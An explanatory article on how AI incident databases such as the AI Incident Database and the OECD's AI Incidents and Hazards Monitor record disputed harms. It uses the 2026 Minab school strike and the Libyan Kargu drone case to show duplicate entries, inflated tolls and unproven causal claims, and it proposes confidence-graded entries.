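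Only the companies have enough users for a direct test. If OpenAI gave a new safeguard to 100 million randomly chosen users a year before giving it to another 100 million, each group would have about 9,000 suicides in that year at the average rate, and the company could detect a difference of around 3 per cent. OpenAI would have to match its accounts to death registers, which raises privacy problems, and it would be wrong to withhold a safeguard for a year if the company already had good reason to think it saved lives. A delay of a few weeks, which is common when companies release software, would raise fewer objections, but the test could then detect only a much larger effect.

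## How AI incident databases record disputed harms

Incident databases are public collections of reports of harms or near-harms linked to AI systems. The best known are the AI Incident Database, whose editors work mainly from public submissions, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Both are useful for finding cases, but neither investigates them, so an entry can still list a death toll or cause taken from early news reports long after better evidence appears.

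### Human editors and language models

The AI Incident Database accepts an event as an incident if someone alleges that an AI system played a part in harming or nearly harming people, property or the environment. It does not require proof. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Human editors decide whether each report belongs in the database and file all reports of the same event under one number. McGregor (2020), who introduced the database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, expected descriptions to change as people learned more, and each entry links to its history.

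The OECD's Monitor is mostly automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and passes on the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. Language models discard irrelevant events and classify the rest as incidents, which have led to harm, or hazards, which plausibly could.
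3. The models then classify each article separately. If the articles disagree, the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title, summary and other details from three of the articles.
5. The software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the Monitor, and a model decides whether to merge any of them with the new event.

The software keeps adding articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as separate events. The model writes the summary only once, when the event enters the Monitor. The OECD does not verify the articles, and each entry carries a notice that the entry does not represent the organisation's official views. A journalist who cites an entry as something "the OECD found" therefore gives it too much authority.

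Automation has made the Monitor much larger than the AI Incident Database. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) wrote *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, the Monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, and the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents.

### The Monitor's entry on Minab

The Monitor's 13 March 2026 entry on the school strike is titled *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*. A model wrote the entry's two-sentence summary, which contains four main claims.

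| Claim in the entry | Evidence on 13 March | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir developed Project Maven, which the US and Israeli militaries used | Good for US use, but Project Maven is the Pentagon programme and Palantir's product is the Maven Smart System | Much the same |
| Maven had "a central role" in speeding up target selection | The Washington Post had reported that Maven suggested and ranked targets | Stronger, after Bloomberg's report that target lists took minutes |
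| Its recommendations "contributed to a mistaken attack" on the school | A leaked finding of a targeting error, but apparently no official account of a recommendation to strike the school | Unnamed officials say Maven recommended the site, but its contribution is unproven |
| "Over 175 civilian deaths" | An official toll of 168, and "at least 175" in some news reports | 156 from the prosecutor, 157 to 168 from Airwars |

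The claim about the cause had the least support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 11 March that US Central Command had declined to comment on whether AI had a role. Members of Congress were still asking about this the next day, and officials had told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. The Monitor's explanation of its label does not mention the school. The model's stated reason was that AI tools were integral to a military campaign that had harmed people. This supports the claim that AI was involved in the campaign, but not that it helped cause this strike. The claim about the cause was a guess in March, though Bloomberg's report in September made it more plausible.

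The error probably arose when the model or one of its sources changed "at least 175" to "over 175". Even 175 is above Airwars' range of 157 to 168. A copy of the entry from 23 November still has "over 175" and no note of any revision, more than seven months after the prosecutor lowered the toll to 156.

### One strike, several entries

At least four later entries in the Monitor also cover the deaths at Minab: *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026) and *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026).

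| Date of entry | AI's alleged role | Toll | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Claude "caused a fatal targeting error" | 165–180 | Hazard |
| 14 April | Maven's recommendations led to attacks, including "a school bombing" | None given | Incident |
| 2 May | A "target recognition error" | Over 160 | Hazard, according to the explanation |
| 9 June | Claude was "reportedly involved" | Around 120 children | Incident |

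The May entry does not name the school but almost certainly refers to the one in Minab. Adding the lowest figure from each of these entries and the 13 March entry gives 620 deaths (175 + 165 + 160 + 120), about four times the real toll.

The entry of 18 March labels an event with up to 180 deaths as a hazard, meaning one that has not yet harmed anyone. It lists six articles from Italian-language outlets, mostly about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Only one described a fatal error at Minab, and the models classified that article as an incident. They classified three others as hazards and two as background information, so the majority rule made the whole event a hazard. The model-written summary is still mainly about the strike. In the May entry, the explanation is about a contract for software to detect sea mines.

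The claim that Claude caused the error also goes well beyond the evidence. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that in this attack US forces may not have used the part of Maven that runs on Claude.

A search for Minab would also find *Trump Claims AI-Generated Images May Fabricate Evidence of Minab School Attack* (2026). The Monitor classifies this as a hazard because fabricated images could spread misinformation. The entry may be reasonable, but it concerns a different harm from the strike.

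### Minab and Libya in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database's human-edited entry, *Incident 1492*, is more careful. It describes a "purportedly" AI-enabled system that was "reportedly implicated" in the strike, and places Maven in "the campaign's targeting workflow" without claiming that it chose the school. The toll of "at least 150" is still correct because the editors gave a cautious minimum. The entry has gone from one news report in an earlier listing to two in the current version.

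The labels attached to the entry omit the qualifications in its text. A language model labelled the cause "AI" using an MIT scheme that classifies incidents by what the source presents as the main cause. The AI Incident Database uses language models to classify reports because the number of reports could grow beyond what people can handle. One of the two reports under that label is a Guardian article whose headline begins "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing" and goes on to call the truth "far more worrying". Anyone who downloads the table and only counts the rows marked "AI" won't see the word "purportedly" wherever it appears in the text.

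The same thing happened with the Libyan drone. The database's English title is "Autonomous Kargu-2 Drone Allegedly Remotely Used to Hunt down Libyan Soldiers", which leaves open who or what chose the targets. *Incident 121* gives the date as 27 March 2020, although the UN experts gave none for any Kargu-2 attack. A line headed "Alleged" lists Libyan soldiers as harmed, and the machine label again lists AI as the main cause, this time with intent. The entry also includes an NPR report in which experts questioned the casualties and the drone's autonomy.

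The OECD's Monitor has entries on the Kargu drone, but it is unclear whether any of them covers the alleged attack in Libya. *AI-Enabled KARGU Drone Successfully Destroys Armored Target with Armor-Piercing Warhead* (2024) records a weapons test and counts the destroyed target as direct harm to property. *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025) is about upgrades and sales. A count of Kargu entries would therefore include a test and a sales report alongside any entry on the alleged attack.

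In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, the database's editors (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents. Some had no clear start or end, some were nearly identical to others, and some harmed society without an identifiable victim. The editors noted that it may be impossible to tell whether a harm would have happened without the AI, even if companies are required to report incidents. They argued that uncertainty should not stop people from recording incidents, but acknowledged that their core editing method did not explicitly deal with it.

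In one of the database's optional classification schemes, annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and save the passage they relied on. In 2024 the scheme covered only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the total. If editors applied the same distinction to every entry's causal claim, readers could filter out the unproven ones.

### Errors from counting entries

A harm enters a database only if someone detects it, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up and accepts the report. Mengesha and colleagues point out that biases at these six steps multiply. Suppose a dramatic crash in the United States has a 90 per cent chance of passing each step, and a wrongful refusal of credit in a poor country has a 50 per cent chance. The crash then has a 53 per cent chance of entering the database and the refusal has a 1.6 per cent chance, so the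 database could show equal numbers of both even if such refusals were 34 times as common.

In AIAAIC, another incident collection, 46.9 per cent of incidents were in the United States, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), though some of that share may reflect how much AI Americans use. A small group of 123 named contributors made 84 per cent of the submissions to the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) adds that one prolific contributor often submits many of the articles about an incident, so the number of articles is a poor measure of public attention.

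Mengesha and colleagues searched the Monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The apparent tenfold rise came mostly from repeated coverage, including reports of lawsuits long after the events, and the remaining cases are too few to establish a trend.

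Incident databases can record allegations as facts. In the Minab case, a model generated the statement that Maven had contributed while Congress was still asking whether it had. Even if an editor writes "alleged" in an entry, a researcher who counts entries by their labels will miss it.

**Mixed definitions and units.** The AI Incident Database includes near-harms, while the OECD puts potential harms in a separate category. Definitions of AI also differ. The AI Incident Database's third entry covers the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, although the plane's MCAS flight-control software had no trained model, so adding up deaths across the database would include 346 from conventional automation. An entry may cover anything from one person to a whole population. The self-harm search matched 12 AI Incident Database entries for 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues used software to estimate that these represented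 between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Two broad entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statistics, accounted for nearly all the estimated cases.

Even a perfect count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because the number of incidents also depends on how much people use AI. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and that the chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, they estimated 12 million conversations, 4 million of them with bad responses. The number of conversations with bad responses therefore rose by two-thirds, while their share of all such conversations fell from 60 to 33 per cent. The estimates rely on OpenAI's figures and assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, so the direction of change is more reliable than the percentages.

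### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The EU's AI Act sets a stricter test than the public databases. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

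Reports also have outer time limits, which run from when the provider or user learns of the incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists them as two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. A provider can file an incomplete report first and add to it later. This suits disputed harms because the authority learns of a suspicion early without treating it as a finding.

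The reporting duty starts in December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring, and in August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a strike like the one at Minab would not have to be reported even if a European military carried it out with a European system.

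The new reports may not improve the public databases much either. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the authorities that receive them have no mandate to combine or publish them. The legal count could also err in the opposite direction from the press, because the company that investigates has a reason not to find a causal link. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that public databases lack the developer's data needed to analyse causes, so an outsider would have trouble challenging the company's conclusion.

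### Early warning or reliable counts

The case for including disputed harms is that proof often comes too late to be useful. More than nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon has still not published its findings, so a database that required an official finding would have no entry for it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Companies therefore need outside reports too, and the people who submit them rarely know the cause.

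The case for strict recording is that people use databases to compare companies, products and years. A false entry can damage a company's reputation, and many weak ones can hide a real increase. Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI harms are so underreported that, for most of them, even a database that overcounts somewhat probably gives a reasonable lower bound. That may be true of chatbot harms as a whole, but it is false for the deaths at Minab.

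Suppose that 1,000 allegations reach a database and that AI really contributed to the harm in 300 of them.

| Policy | True cases included | False cases included | Total entries | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 270 | 280 | 550 | 49% |
| Strict | 120 | 35 | 155 | 77% |

The inclusive database is better for warnings because it misses only 30 real cases, while the strict one misses 180. The strict database is better for someone who needs to trust an individual entry. But neither total is close to 300, so a strict policy does not by itself produce an accurate count.

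### An entry that serves both purposes

A database can avoid choosing one policy by recording its confidence in each claim separately. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting form on which people mark dates and numbers of victims as known, estimated or unknown. The entry below extends that idea to the AI system's role, using the public evidence on Minab.

| Field | Entry | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
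| Event | Missiles hit a primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026 | Almost certain | Satellite images and videos |
| Toll range | 157 to 168 dead at the school and clinic, with an unborn child not counted separately | Likely, but the minimum may include two duplicates and omit a driver | Airwars' named list |
| Who acted | US forces | Very likely | UN mission, open-source investigations and leaked US findings |
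| AI involvement: campaign | The US military used Maven, which includes trained models | Almost certain | Public descriptions and press reports |
| AI involvement: this site | Maven recommended it | Likely | Unnamed officials quoted by Bloomberg |
| AI involvement: component | A trained model produced the recommendation | Unknown | None |
| Causal contribution | Alleged, but not established in comparison with a target list built by hand | Low | Conflicting anonymous accounts |
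| Revision date | 5 December 2026 | Not applicable | Log of earlier versions |

On 13 March, the same form would have listed a toll range of "82 named, up to 175 reported", Maven's involvement at this site as "unknown" and its contribution as "alleged". A researcher looking for early warnings could have found the case that day, but someone counting deaths to which AI had been shown to contribute would have added none for Minab, either then or in December.

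The main drawback of a yearly check is the time it would take editors. At ten minutes per entry, they would need about 240 hours to check the AI Incident Database's 1,460 incidents. The Monitor's 14,530 entries would take about 2,400 hours, more than a full-time job, so the OECD would probably have to start with entries that involve deaths. Its software could help because it already searches for similar entries whenever a new event arrives. When the April article about Maven and the school came in, for example, the software could have sent the March entry to an editor for review.

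Editors should also record the date of each check, even when it leaves the toll unchanged. Otherwise a reader in December who finds a toll dated March cannot tell whether anyone has checked it since.
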